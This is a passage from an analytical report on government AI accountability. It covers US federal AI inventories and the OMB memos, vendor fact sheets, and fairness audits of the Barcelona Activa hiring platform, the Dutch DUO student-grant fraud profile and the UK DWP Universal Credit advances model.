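M-25-21 made it easier to decide that a listed use isn't high-stakes. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could make that decision, after a documented risk assessment of the particular system. Under M-25-21, "an appropriate agency official" can make it and notify the chief AI officer in writing. Agencies still have to publish a summary of each decision. The decision arguably needs a stricter procedure than a waiver, because it lifts all the requirements and a waiver lifts only one.

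The two administrations gave different reasons for their rules. In 2024, OMB argued that agencies could gain a lot from AI but had to manage specific risks to people's rights and safety when they relied on it. In 2025, it put speed first, telling agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" in pursuit of American dominance in AI. In a White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing processes.

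Trump had already revoked the Biden order behind M-24-10, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that this did not undo what agencies had done under it. The memos do show continuity on testing, monitoring and training, but not on notice or comparisons between groups.

### Linking three years of inventories

OMB combines the agencies' lists into one public inventory. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) compared the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions. A palimpsest is a manuscript that has been scraped and written over. Three of the four researchers had also studied Canada's register, and the team again used the ADMAPS dimensions to analyze the entries.

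The federal AI inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The number of fields in each entry rose from 10 to 62 and then fell to 36. OMB dropped questions about what an agency had done to detect and reduce performance gaps between groups, and about whether the AI could act without a person. It added one about training for people who operate high-impact systems.

The editions share no reliable identification numbers, so the researchers worked out which entries described the same system. They first linked entries with matching titles. For the rest, a program scored how similar the titles, descriptions and offices were, and the lead researcher accepted or rejected the likely pairs by hand. This produced 1,332 links between 2024 and 2025. Of the linked uses, 272 were listed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, and most of those were listed as high-impact in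 2025.

| Class in 2025 | Number of the 272 | What the agency then had to report |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 228 | Safeguards, once the system is in use |
| Presumed high-impact, but determined not to be | 16 | A written reason |
| Not high-impact | 28 | Neither |

For the 44 uses in the last two rows, agencies no longer had to follow the required practices or answer questions about them. They gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses that moved straight to "not high-impact", including all of those from the Department of Veterans Affairs. But 13 linked uses that had been classified in 2024 as affecting neither rights nor safety became high-impact.

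The Justice Department uses LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial records-search service. In 2024 the department classed the tool as rights-impacting, which meant the department had to say whether it had done an impact assessment. It left the answer blank. In 2025 it described the tool's outputs in the same words but reclassified the tool as "presumed high-impact, but determined not to be". The question about an impact assessment no longer applied, so the record no longer showed a missing answer, although the department had not reported doing an assessment.

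The department may have been right to reclassify Accurint. An investigator who looks up an address might not treat the result as a principal basis for any decision or action, and the 2025 presumption is narrower than the old one. But its stated reason only negated OMB's definition, and the department gave the same sentence for all 32 of its uses in this class, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone looked at how investigators use the tool.

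Another of its tools, PATTERN, scores the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. It appears twice in the 2025 inventory, because the Office of Justice Programs and the Bureau of Prisons each listed it, but only the Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact.

### How much comes from two departments

Das and colleagues found only 69 different texts among 109 written justifications, and they suggest that many agencies may have assessed broad types of AI instead of individual uses. But most of the repetition in their data comes from the Justice Department, which submitted 32 identical entries. The other 77 justifications contain at least 68 different texts. Some of these are still weak, such as the Energy Department's statements that it had not yet determined the impact.

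In 2025, agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 high-impact systems already in use, or 44.9% of them. Veterans Affairs accounts for 94 of the 102. Agencies reported established operator training for only 18.1% of the systems, but Veterans Affairs left that question blank every time and the Justice Department always answered that training was in progress. Without the 94 Veterans Affairs systems, the share with established training would be about 31%. That is still low for systems that affect people's rights or safety, and the entries don't cover what operators learn about when to override the AI.

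Veterans Affairs also removed information it had previously published. Its Care Assessment Needs Score estimates a patient's risk of hospitalisation or death. In 2024 the department reported that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left the questions about data and demographic variables blank, although nothing in the inventory indicated that the model had changed.

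Agencies rarely present fairness as a benefit of their AI. In a keyword search of 2,821 answers about benefits, the researchers found words related to efficiency in 44.7% and words related to equity or fairness in 0.5%, or 13 answers. These counts are weak evidence of how the systems treat people, because an agency that buys software to sort documents would naturally mention the time it saves.

The researchers studied what agencies wrote and did not observe any system in use. A blank field may mean that a safeguard is missing or only that nobody filled it in. About 800 of the 2,133 entries from 2024 have no match in 2025, and the researchers can't tell which of those systems the agencies dropped and which they renamed or merged. Entries would be harder to match if an agency rewrote the description while reclassifying the system, so the true number of reclassified uses could be higher than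 44. The researchers closely read only entries that agencies had at some point classed as, or presumed to be, high-stakes.

### What auditors found missing

Inventory entries can be compared over time only if agencies report their systems. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has repeatedly found gaps in the inventories. In December 2023, GAO reported that five of the 20 inventories it checked had comprehensive information on every entry, while the other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. In a separate audit, GAO recommended that the Department of Homeland Security start verifying its inventory submissions, and the department agreed.

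The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 to 2024. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* (2026) reports that the agency released its first in March 2026, listing seven uses, all at an early stage.

The most detailed audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. More than a quarter of the entries in the IRS's AI inventory did not explain how the AI would benefit the agency. The inventory also omitted several tools that the IRS had under contract to help build criminal cases. The IRS agreed with all eight of the auditors' recommendations, including better checks on entries and a search for existing contracts that involve AI.

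The IRS keeps a longer list of AI uses internally than it publishes, because agencies may withhold sensitive uses and some research. In June 2025 the internal list included 126 active uses. GAO found that 61 of them could have been made public, but only 25 of those appeared in the Treasury Department's inventory the following January. Some of the withheld uses may concern tax enforcement, where publishing details could help people avoid detection. Most of the IRS's compliance tools score tax returns or recommend cases for an official to consider, but one pauses refunds for suspected identity theft before any employee looks at the case.

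The auditors also found that the IRS started 43 of its AI uses before August 2022 but did not add them to its internal inventory until 2023 or later. If other agencies were as slow, some of the growth from 710 to 3,611 entries reflects better reporting of old systems. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how quickly the government is adopting AI.

### The April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 gave agencies a year to put the required practices in place for high-impact AI. There were early signs that some would struggle. Agencies were supposed to publish compliance plans by the end of September 2025, but FedScoop (2025), a news site that covers federal technology, could find only about 20 when it reported on them.

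After the deadline, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. According to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, the replies and updated inventories varied widely:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the safeguard answers for 90 systems and moved four others out of use |
| Labor | Reported full compliance and said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
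| NASA | Said it had removed non-compliant uses, but had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact system |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system, and its one high-impact system in use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no update |

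Veterans Affairs completed its answers within weeks of the deadline, which suggests that the 94 blanks were partly due to late paperwork. The researchers used a consolidated file that did not include this update. The answers are the department's own account, and nobody outside it has reported checking them.

Agencies hardly used waivers. The only active one that the reporters described was at the Energy Department, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department waived independent review of the tool, although the tool needed no waiver because the department had classed it as not high-impact. Officials have little reason to ask for a waiver, because reclassifying a system achieves more and involves less work. The small number of waivers could also mean that most agencies met the requirements.

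Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, more than three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department filled in most of the missing answers on safeguards but removed others. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its published safeguard details. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved its licence-plate tool from "deployed" back to "pilot", a stage that can be exempt from the required practices, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. The department also upgraded an airport screening tool to high-impact and described its safeguards.

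Some of the department's explanations meet OMB's test but leave the main concern unanswered. FedScoop reported that the department had decided in January that ELITE, a Palantir tool that produces leads, was not high-impact because it produced only address data. Officers who go to a wrong address can still harm whoever lives there, even though the address itself is not a decision.

### Systems that agencies stopped

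The Department of Labor's statement is the most direct claim that the rules led an agency to stop using AI, but the department did not name any system, and its wording would be true even if every system had passed. Around the deadline, Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact systems back to an earlier stage or retired them, without publishing an explanation.

The most important system to be retired was ICE's Hurricane Score, in use since February 2019. It rated people living in the community during immigration proceedings from one to five, with higher scores for those who seemed more likely to abscond. By July 2026 ICE had retired it, along with an AI tool for screening job applicants' résumés that it had introduced that January. Both were high-impact, so ICE would have had to complete the required practices to keep them. But it gave no public reason for either decision, and it may have found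 the tools unhelpful or replaced them.

ICE may also have changed the Hurricane Score's design before retiring it. Das and colleagues found that its 2024 inventory entry listed country of origin among the model's demographic variables and acknowledged a risk of bias, while the 2025 entry mentioned neither. Removing the variable would have mattered to the people the model scored, but ICE could equally have edited only the entry.

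## Bought systems: vendor fact sheets and a hiring audit in Barcelona

Some of the American systems in the previous section, such as LexisNexis Accurint and Palantir's ELITE, are commercial products, and outside vendors built more than a third of the systems in Canada's register. An agency that buys an algorithm can answer questions about its fairness only if the vendor supplies the answers or lets the agency test the product. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of records requests to 42 US agencies, which found that the agencies consistently lacked basic facts about their own systems, such as what data the developers had used to train them.

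### Putting fairness into the contract

An agency has the most influence over a vendor before signing a contract, while it can still buy from a competitor. Afterwards, the vendor owes the agency little beyond what the contract requires.

Suppose a benefit office is buying the fraud model from the first section. A useful fairness clause would name the measure, the groups, the test data and the largest gap the office will accept. A clause that only required a "fair" model would be nearly useless, because the vendor could point to the model's equal false positive rates while the office objected to its unequal precision. The contract could also let outside experts test the model, require the vendor to announce changes to it, and let the office end the contract if the model fails a later test. The vendor could agree to all of this without publishing how the model works.

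Barcelona has tried to build such checks into its purchasing. After adopting an AI strategy in 2021, the city approved a protocol that combines public procurement steps with the life cycle of an AI system, data protection and ethical standards. According to Ajuntament de Barcelona's *Estratègia per a l’adopció ètica, democràtica i sostenible de la intel·ligència artificial* (2026), the city plans to adapt the protocol to the EU's AI Act. The city also plans ways to make sure staff apply it, which suggests they have not always done so.

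Smaller governments often lack the staff to write and enforce such terms. Many American ones use a shared form instead.

### What vendors wrote on the fact sheets

State and local governments in the United States formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and it now has more than 600 public bodies as members. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions for vendors about a product's purpose, training data, performance and governance. Agencies may include the form in a tender or ask for it in early conversations. Vendors have to fill one out to join the coalition, which keeps a searchable registry of completed forms. The coalition mainly checks that a form is complete and leaves each government to judge the answers.

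Kuehnert and colleagues analysed the 39 forms that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers separately scored the answers from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies.

Vendors were most open about what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for describing the intended use and its limits. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, including one that wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Ten others named the type of data, such as old permit files, but rarely said which towns or people it came from.

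Answers about testing were no better. More than half of the forms reported no performance results (the paper gives the count as both 21 and 22), and 18 of these named a measure but gave no number. Some vendors gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy in "internal testing", but did not describe the test. No vendor had tested on a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products. Several reported how much time their product saved, which an agency would want to know but which does not measure errors.

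The researchers found that vendors rarely reported tests that could have exposed a weakness or harm. The study did not score answers about bias separately. One vendor wrote that a mandatory human review dealt with bias. To judge that claim, a buyer would need to know what the reviewers look for and how often they overrule the system. Another, asked when its product performs poorly, answered that this depended on the use case.

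A low score means that a vendor wrote little, but the vendor may still have tested its product thoroughly. Vendors told the researchers that public-records laws could let competitors see their answers. Many also build on other companies' models, such as GPT-4, and cannot see how those were trained. These are good reasons to leave out methods and training data, but not error rates by group, which a vendor can measure on its finished product and publish without revealing how it works.

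### How purchasing staff used the forms

Public employees wanted different things from the forms. A city finance specialist cared only whether a product solved the problem and did not want technical detail. An AI programme manager in a larger city always looked at training data, out of concern for women and people of colour. Vendors and staff acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed answers. Agencies therefore often relied on certificates such as SOC 2, a security standard, but there is no comparable certificate for bias.

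Other staff used the form to start a conversation with the vendor. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave imperfect answers in good faith because it trusted the city not to use them against it. Kuehnert and colleagues think starting a conversation is the most realistic use of the form. They advise the coalition against certifying products based on the forms alone, and suggest adding pilots, independent audits and exchanges between governments that have bought the same product.

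This is sensible, but a conversation protects the public only if the agency has it before signing and writes the important answers into the contract. The researchers report no agency that rejected a product or negotiated a term because of a form. On the four-level scale, they found evidence of paperwork, along with some better conversations. Their sample probably makes the form look more effective than it would be elsewhere, since the vendors and agencies had all chosen to deal with the coalition, where the researchers volunteered.

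### Seven stages at Barcelona Activa

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers by having its analysts search TalentClue, a private recruitment platform. Galdón-Clavell audited the process using about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

| Stage | What happens | What the agency did not record or could not see |
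|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends the job description, requirements, hours and salary | Whether the requirements shut out some groups without good reason |
| 2. Assignment | The agency gives the vacancy to one analyst | Whether different analysts would decide alike |
| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search terms | Which terms the analyst chose |
| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks profiles | How it does so, and which filters the analyst used |
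| 5. Results | TalentClue shows the matching profiles | Which profiles it left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst reviews the profiles and picks candidates | Why the analyst chose or rejected someone |
| 7. Handoff | The employer interviews candidates and decides | Why employers rejected candidates, and often whom they hired |

Only stages 4 and 5 depend mainly on software, so a test of TalentClue alone would miss an employer who demands unnecessary experience or an analyst who passes over older women.

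### Equal hiring and unequal shortlists

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The comparison between women and men changes when shortlisting rates are separated by type of job. The last column shows the ratio of women's selection rate to men's.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
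| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Analysts would have shortlisted 7.43% of the women and 9.45% of the men whom the process matched to mid-salary vacancies. The ratio of these rates, 0.786, is just below the American four-fifths benchmark, which has no numerical equivalent in EU or Spanish law. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, the ratio was 0.77.

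The overall result hid this gap because it counted every hire equally, so a woman hired for a part-time job at €14,000 balanced a man hired for a full-time job at €23,000. The process also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 lower than those matched to men. Women were matched to lower-paid vacancies in 15 of the 20 sectors, so their concentration in low-paid sectors doesn't fully explain the difference.

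An audit that compared overall shortlisting rates would have found a gap, because in 2017 men's rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit limited to overall rates would have cleared the system, but that is true only of hiring rates, which were equal. The hiring result is also less reliable than the shortlisting result, because the agency did not systematically collect outcomes from employers.

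The overall gap in shortlisting then narrowed to about 1.3 points in 2022, while analysts went from shortlisting about 18% of all candidates to 9%. If the gap had only shrunk in proportion to the shortlisting rate, it would have been about 3.3 points, so women's relative position improved. Nobody documented a deliberate change that would explain this. Galdón-Clavell does not give the salary figures year by year, so the ratio of 0.786 may describe 2017 better than 2022.

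The audit also cannot show what caused the gaps, because its data contain nothing about candidates' skills or experience. Analysts may have shortlisted fewer women because of prejudice, because TalentClue ranked women lower, or because fewer of them met the employer's requirements. The paper also does not explain why men's overall shortlisting rate (11.89%) is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. The bands must leave out many entries or use a different base.

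New York City's Local Law 144 uses the same kind of ratio. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission independent bias audits and publish selection rate ratios by sex and race. A 2024 study found that 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit, and a 2025 study analysed 116 public audits. Neither figure measures compliance because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, as *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes.

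### Why the figure for non-binary candidates is uncertain

Analysts shortlisted 3.51% of non-binary candidates and 11.89% of men, a ratio of 0.295. The non-binary group has only 285 entries, of which ten were shortlisted. At the men's rate, about 34 would have been. A standard 95% interval for the non-binary rate is roughly 2% to 6%, which puts the ratio between about 0.16 and 0.53, still far below 0.8.

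The real uncertainty is larger, because that interval assumes 285 separate people. If the 285 are candidate-vacancy pairs, like the other entries, a few people poorly matched to many vacancies could produce most of the gap. Galdón-Clavell calls the result indicative and adds that some candidates may have hidden their gender for fear of discrimination.

The audit also found that the agency forwarded no non-binary candidates to employers. This is weak evidence of bias because the group had only 285 entries. The agency forwarded 0.518% of entries for Spanish candidates, the highest rate of any origin group, and at that rate 285 entries would produce one or two referrals.

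Some of the other results for small groups also have problems. The paper reports 242 entries for candidates from outside the EU and says the agency forwarded 0.077% of them. These figures cannot both be right, because even one of 242 would be about 0.4%. The finding on age rests on much more data. People over 55 made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but did not appear in the records at all, although the cause could be low registration, filtering or how the dataset was prepared.

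### What the vendor did not share

TalentClue's maker did not give Barcelona Activa or the auditors its matching rules, the weight it gives each signal, or any fairness test results. Neither could tell whether the platform looks for exact words or similar meanings, which matters to a candidate who describes the same job in different words, as someone trained abroad might. Galdón-Clavell warns that systems trained on past hiring reproduce past bias, but nobody outside the company knows whether TalentClue was trained that way.

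The agency could have learned a lot without the vendor's help. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency could have recorded each use of those filters, along with the search terms. It could also have created pairs of test profiles that differed only in sex or age and checked which appeared in the results. It would have needed the vendor to find out why the platform ranked one profile above the other. Galdón-Clavell recommends that agencies make access to documentation, test results and operating data a condition of purchase. By the time of the audit, Barcelona Activa had been using the platform for years, and the city did not yet have its protocol for buying algorithms in 2017, when the records begin.

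### Who did the audit, and what happened next

Galdón-Clavell is the founder and chief executive of Eticas.ai, the company that carried out the audit. The EU paid for the audit through FINDHR, a research project on discrimination in hiring. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists Eticas as a partner in the project. The funding limited the audit to bias and fairness, which left out privacy. Eticas was independent of both the agency and the platform, but it has an interest in the recommendation that organisations monitor fairness continuously with help from outside evaluators. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that the company built to help employers comply with New York's law.

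Barcelona Activa cooperated with the audit but is not known to have changed anything because of it. Women's shortlisting improved between 2017 and 2022, but that was the period the auditors studied, so their findings cannot have caused the improvement.

The agency's rules for employers cover two of the gaps in the table. The 2026 edition of Barcelona Activa's *Protocolo para la gestión de las ofertas* bars discriminatory vacancies. It also requires employers to report the result of each selection, and those that don't may be unable to post new vacancies for three months. If employers comply, the agency could find out whom they reject. But the 2024 edition already had the same clauses, and neither edition mentions the audit. The rules are for employers, so they don't show whether analysts now record their search terms or whether the agency has asked TalentClue's maker for test results.

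## Audits of fraud profiles in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom

The auditors in Barcelona could compare men and women because the agency recorded candidates' gender. Agencies that look for fraud often have no record of ethnic background, the characteristic that worries critics most. This was a problem when auditors examined the profile that the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used to catch students who misused a grant, and when Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested its own model for bias. The Dutch government agreed to pay students back. DWP found large differences between groups but kept using its model.

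### How DUO scored students

Dutch students could get a grant for living away from their parents, and some claimed it while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a points system to help choose which students to check. Holstege and colleagues give the formula in Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*:

risk score = course factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

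The points ranged from 120, for students aged 18 or younger who shared a postcode with their parents, to 5, for students over 24 who lived more than 50 km away. The adjustment added up to 30 points for some students, depending on their registered ages and how long they had lived away from home. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. For example, a 21-year-old who lived 8 km from home got 55 points, and with no adjustment, whether the student counted as high risk depended on the course.

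| Course | Factor | Score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower vocational | 1.2 | 66 | High risk |
| Higher vocational | 1.1 | 61 | High risk |
| Higher professional | 1.0 | 55 | Medium risk |
| University | 0.8 | 44 | Medium risk |

These were fixed rules that did not learn from data. The Dutch Ministry of Education admitted in March 2024 that it and DUO had designed the checks without a sound basis, maintained them poorly and responded too little to warnings.

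### Measuring bias without records of ethnicity

EU data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, and DUO did not know its students' migration background. It therefore asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, to use its own records to count how many grant recipients were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. The office broke the totals down by course, age and distance from parents, rounded them to the nearest ten and published nothing on groups smaller than ten.

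The totals were enough because students with the same course, age group and distance got the same score, apart from the adjustment. Suppose 400 students aged 19 or 20 took a lower vocational course and lived between one and two kilometres from their parents, and 160 of them had a non-European background. All 400 would score 102, so the auditors would know that the profile rated 160 students with that background as high risk, without knowing who they were. Adding up such figures across all the combinations gives an estimate for the whole group.

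The auditors compared the share of each group that the profile rated as high risk, the selection rate described in the first section. They could not use error rates because DUO knew the outcomes only for the 3,179 students whose cases its staff had reviewed. The audit therefore could not measure how well the profile found misuse. Indirect discrimination can be lawful if it is well justified, but DUO would have struggled to justify it because it had designed the checks without a sound basis.

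### The unsupervised bias detection tool

Many auditors cannot get help from a statistics office. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that DUO had brought in to investigate the profile, offers a free tool for such cases. It is "unsupervised" because nobody tells the software which groups to compare. Holstege and colleagues ran it on DUO's 2014 data in these steps:

1. They gave the software each student's course, age group and distance from parents, along with whether the profile rated the student as high risk. They set aside 20% of the students for a final test.
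2. The software started with all the remaining students in one cluster.
3. It chose the cluster in which the ratings varied most. With a yes-or-no rating, this is the cluster where the share of high-risk students is closest to half.
4. It split that cluster in two, grouping students who had the most characteristics in common, and kept the split if both parts were large enough.
5. It repeated steps 3 and 4 until it could make no more splits.
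6. The researchers assigned the students they had set aside to the nearest cluster. They then tested whether the share of high-risk students in each cluster differed from the share among everyone else by more than chance would explain.

The last step guards against false alarms. Software that searches for groups with different results will find some even in random data, so the researchers had to check the differences on students whose data it had not used. They also used a stricter statistical threshold because they were testing several clusters at once.

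The software found three clusters among 214,599 students. The researchers had left out another 34,050 whom the profile could not score, for instance because they didn't know how far the students lived from their parents. They used the Statistics Netherlands totals to estimate how many students in each cluster had a non-European background.

| Students in the cluster | Number | Rated high risk | Non-European background (estimate) |
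|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More often vocational students and living near their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

A rough estimate from these figures is that the profile rated about 28% of students with a non-European background as high risk, and about 18% of the others, assuming background made no difference within a cluster. The true gap was probably larger, because students who lived close to their parents were more likely both to score high and to have a non-European background.

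The 2019 data show a similar pattern, although by then the only new students eligible for the grant were in vocational education. The profile rated 46% of one cluster and 17% of the other as high risk, and an estimated 36% of the first cluster and 14% of the second had a non-European background.

Course and distance probably caused most of the harm. Age partly offset it, because the profile gave younger students more points and students over 22 were more likely to have a non-European background.

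The tool added little in this case. It grouped students by the same three characteristics that DUO's formula used, so it could hardly have found anything except that vocational students living near home scored high, which was already clear from the points table. Linking those students to a migration background required the Statistics Netherlands figures. Holstege and colleagues accept that the tool cannot establish discrimination and describe it as a starting point for human experts. It could be more useful for a model with hundreds of variables and no readable formula, but they did not test it on one. Several of them also work for Algorithm Audit, and they knew from the earlier audit what the tool should find.

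### From press reports to repayment

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | Journalists report on the checks, and DUO stops using the profile |
| 1 March 2024 | The education minister finds indirect discrimination and apologises |
| 22 May 2024 | The minister writes to parliament about the follow-up audit, which used data on migration background |
| November 2024 | The government decides to reverse the penalties |
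| 2 April 2026 | The minister writes to parliament about compensation for further damage |

The journalists worked for NOS op 3, a public news programme, and Investico, an investigative newsroom. DUO first responded that its algorithm did not look at ethnicity or nationality, according to a letter from the Dutch Ministry of Education. This was true but did not explain why so many of the students DUO checked had a migration background. The minister later told the Tweede Kamer that the government had immediately decided that DUO must stop using the profile, and had then ordered an outside review by the accounting firm PwC.

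The finding of discrimination and the apology were based on PwC's review. Algorithm Audit had investigated the profile for DUO by then, and parliament received DUO's internal reports together with PwC's. The figures on migration background came later. In the letter of 22 May, *Studiefinanciering* (Dutch Ministry of Education, 2024), the minister describes the Statistics Netherlands data as a follow-up to the internal investigation.

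The strongest legal reason for repayment was a court ruling in one student's case that DUO could not use its evidence of fraud because it had obtained the evidence through a discriminatory selection process (Dutch Ministry of Education's *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*). The ministry then treated the evidence in all the cases as unlawful. LINDA's *Studenten krijgen onterechte boetes voor studiebeursfraude terug* reported that the government set aside €61 million for more than 10,000 students. According to a letter from the Dutch Ministry of Education, the money was for reversing every financial measure DUO took between 2012 and June 2023 because of risk-based checks.

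The audit therefore did not stop the profile or lead to the apology. It may have made repayment easier to defend, because it came six months before that decision and provided figures where there had been a suspicion about migrant students. The clustering study appeared in 2025, after all the main decisions.

In April 2026 the government was still dealing with claims for other losses from students who had to repay a grant they were entitled to (Dutch Ministry of Education's *Studiefinanciering* (2026)). DUO and the ministry were also still designing a new way to check students.

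### The British model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is the main British benefit for people with low incomes. New claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance. DWP paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in 2024–25. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and staff review the high-risk requests before any money is paid.

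For years DWP kept its tests of the model private. It told MPs that fraudsters could exploit the results, according to Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. Its annual report later mentioned a fairness analysis and said the results raised no immediate concerns, but did not include them. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* criticised this as weak compliance with a request from parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

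The Public Law Project, a legal charity, then obtained the analysis under freedom of information law. The 11-page document, dated February 2024, showed statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality (Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*). The committee drew on the charity's evidence when it concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning" (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias, and an official said that teams not running the system would oversee the work (The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*).

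DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers April 2024 to March 2025 and gives two ratios for each group. The referral ratio is the selection rate ratio, and the other compares precision, the share of referrals in which staff then refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Referral ratio | Precision ratio | DWP's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
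| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

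People over 65 can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances and made up 0.1% of the data, so the figure of 49 matters less than the result for people aged 55 to 65. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were correct little more than half as often.

DWP treated a result as good when both ratios were above 1 or both were below it. This is a poor test. The model referred couples nearly as often as single people, but referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct, and DWP took this as a sign that the model was working. Referrals were almost equally likely to be correct for non-UK and UK nationals, so the model passes one common fairness test. But the share of requests it wrongly referred was more than twice as high for non-UK nationals. DWP needed to decide whether to spread wrongful referrals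 evenly or make referrals equally reliable, and its test ensures neither.

### The protected groups DWP did not measure

DWP reports measuring only one characteristic protected by the Equality Act 2010, age. Universal Credit claimants can choose whether to answer questions about their ethnicity and other characteristics. DWP analyses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants responded, because those who answer may differ from those who don't. Too few of the claimants the model referred had answered, so DWP published no comparison by ethnicity, sex or disability. The 70% rule prevents misleading figures, but a group with a low response rate may never find out how the model affects it.

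DWP also writes that nationality "is not a protected characteristic", but section 9 of the Act defines race to include nationality. The referral ratio of 2.27 is therefore evidence about a protected characteristic, and DWP should have treated it that way.

### Why DWP kept the model

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that keeping the model was reasonable and proportionate. Its main reason was that a person always makes the decision. Staff do not know that a referral came from the model, and DWP mixes in some low-risk requests, which is a good safeguard against staff simply trusting the score. But this also makes a refused claimant unlikely to learn that a model picked out the request, and DWP offers no separate way to challenge the selection.

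The second reason is that referrals cause little delay. Half of the referred claimants whose advances staff approved got their money within a day of asking. DWP does not say how long the slowest cases took, which matters for people who ask for an advance because they can't pay their bills. The one-day figure also leaves out honest claimants whom staff wrongly refused, and DWP counts those cases as correct referrals.

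DWP also says the model is 2.9 times better at finding fraud than a random sample. It describes the sample as combining high-risk and low-risk requests in "equal proportions". If that meant equal numbers, the ratio could not exceed two, because half of the sample would be high-risk requests. DWP probably took the same fraction of each type, but it does not say so.

Peter Schofield, DWP's most senior official, told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff rejected (Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). He credited other controls with preventing far more fraud. The small savings weaken the argument that the model is proportionate, although DWP's stated alternative, demanding evidence from every claimant, would burden many more honest people.

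The analysis led to one commitment, to retrain the model and measure the gaps again. In July 2026 DWP sent the Public Accounts Committee a letter about the model's effectiveness (*Universal Credit advances model effectiveness assessment*, 2026). DWP is not known to have published a new comparison between groups, so there is no public evidence that retraining narrowed any of the gaps.

### What each audit could see

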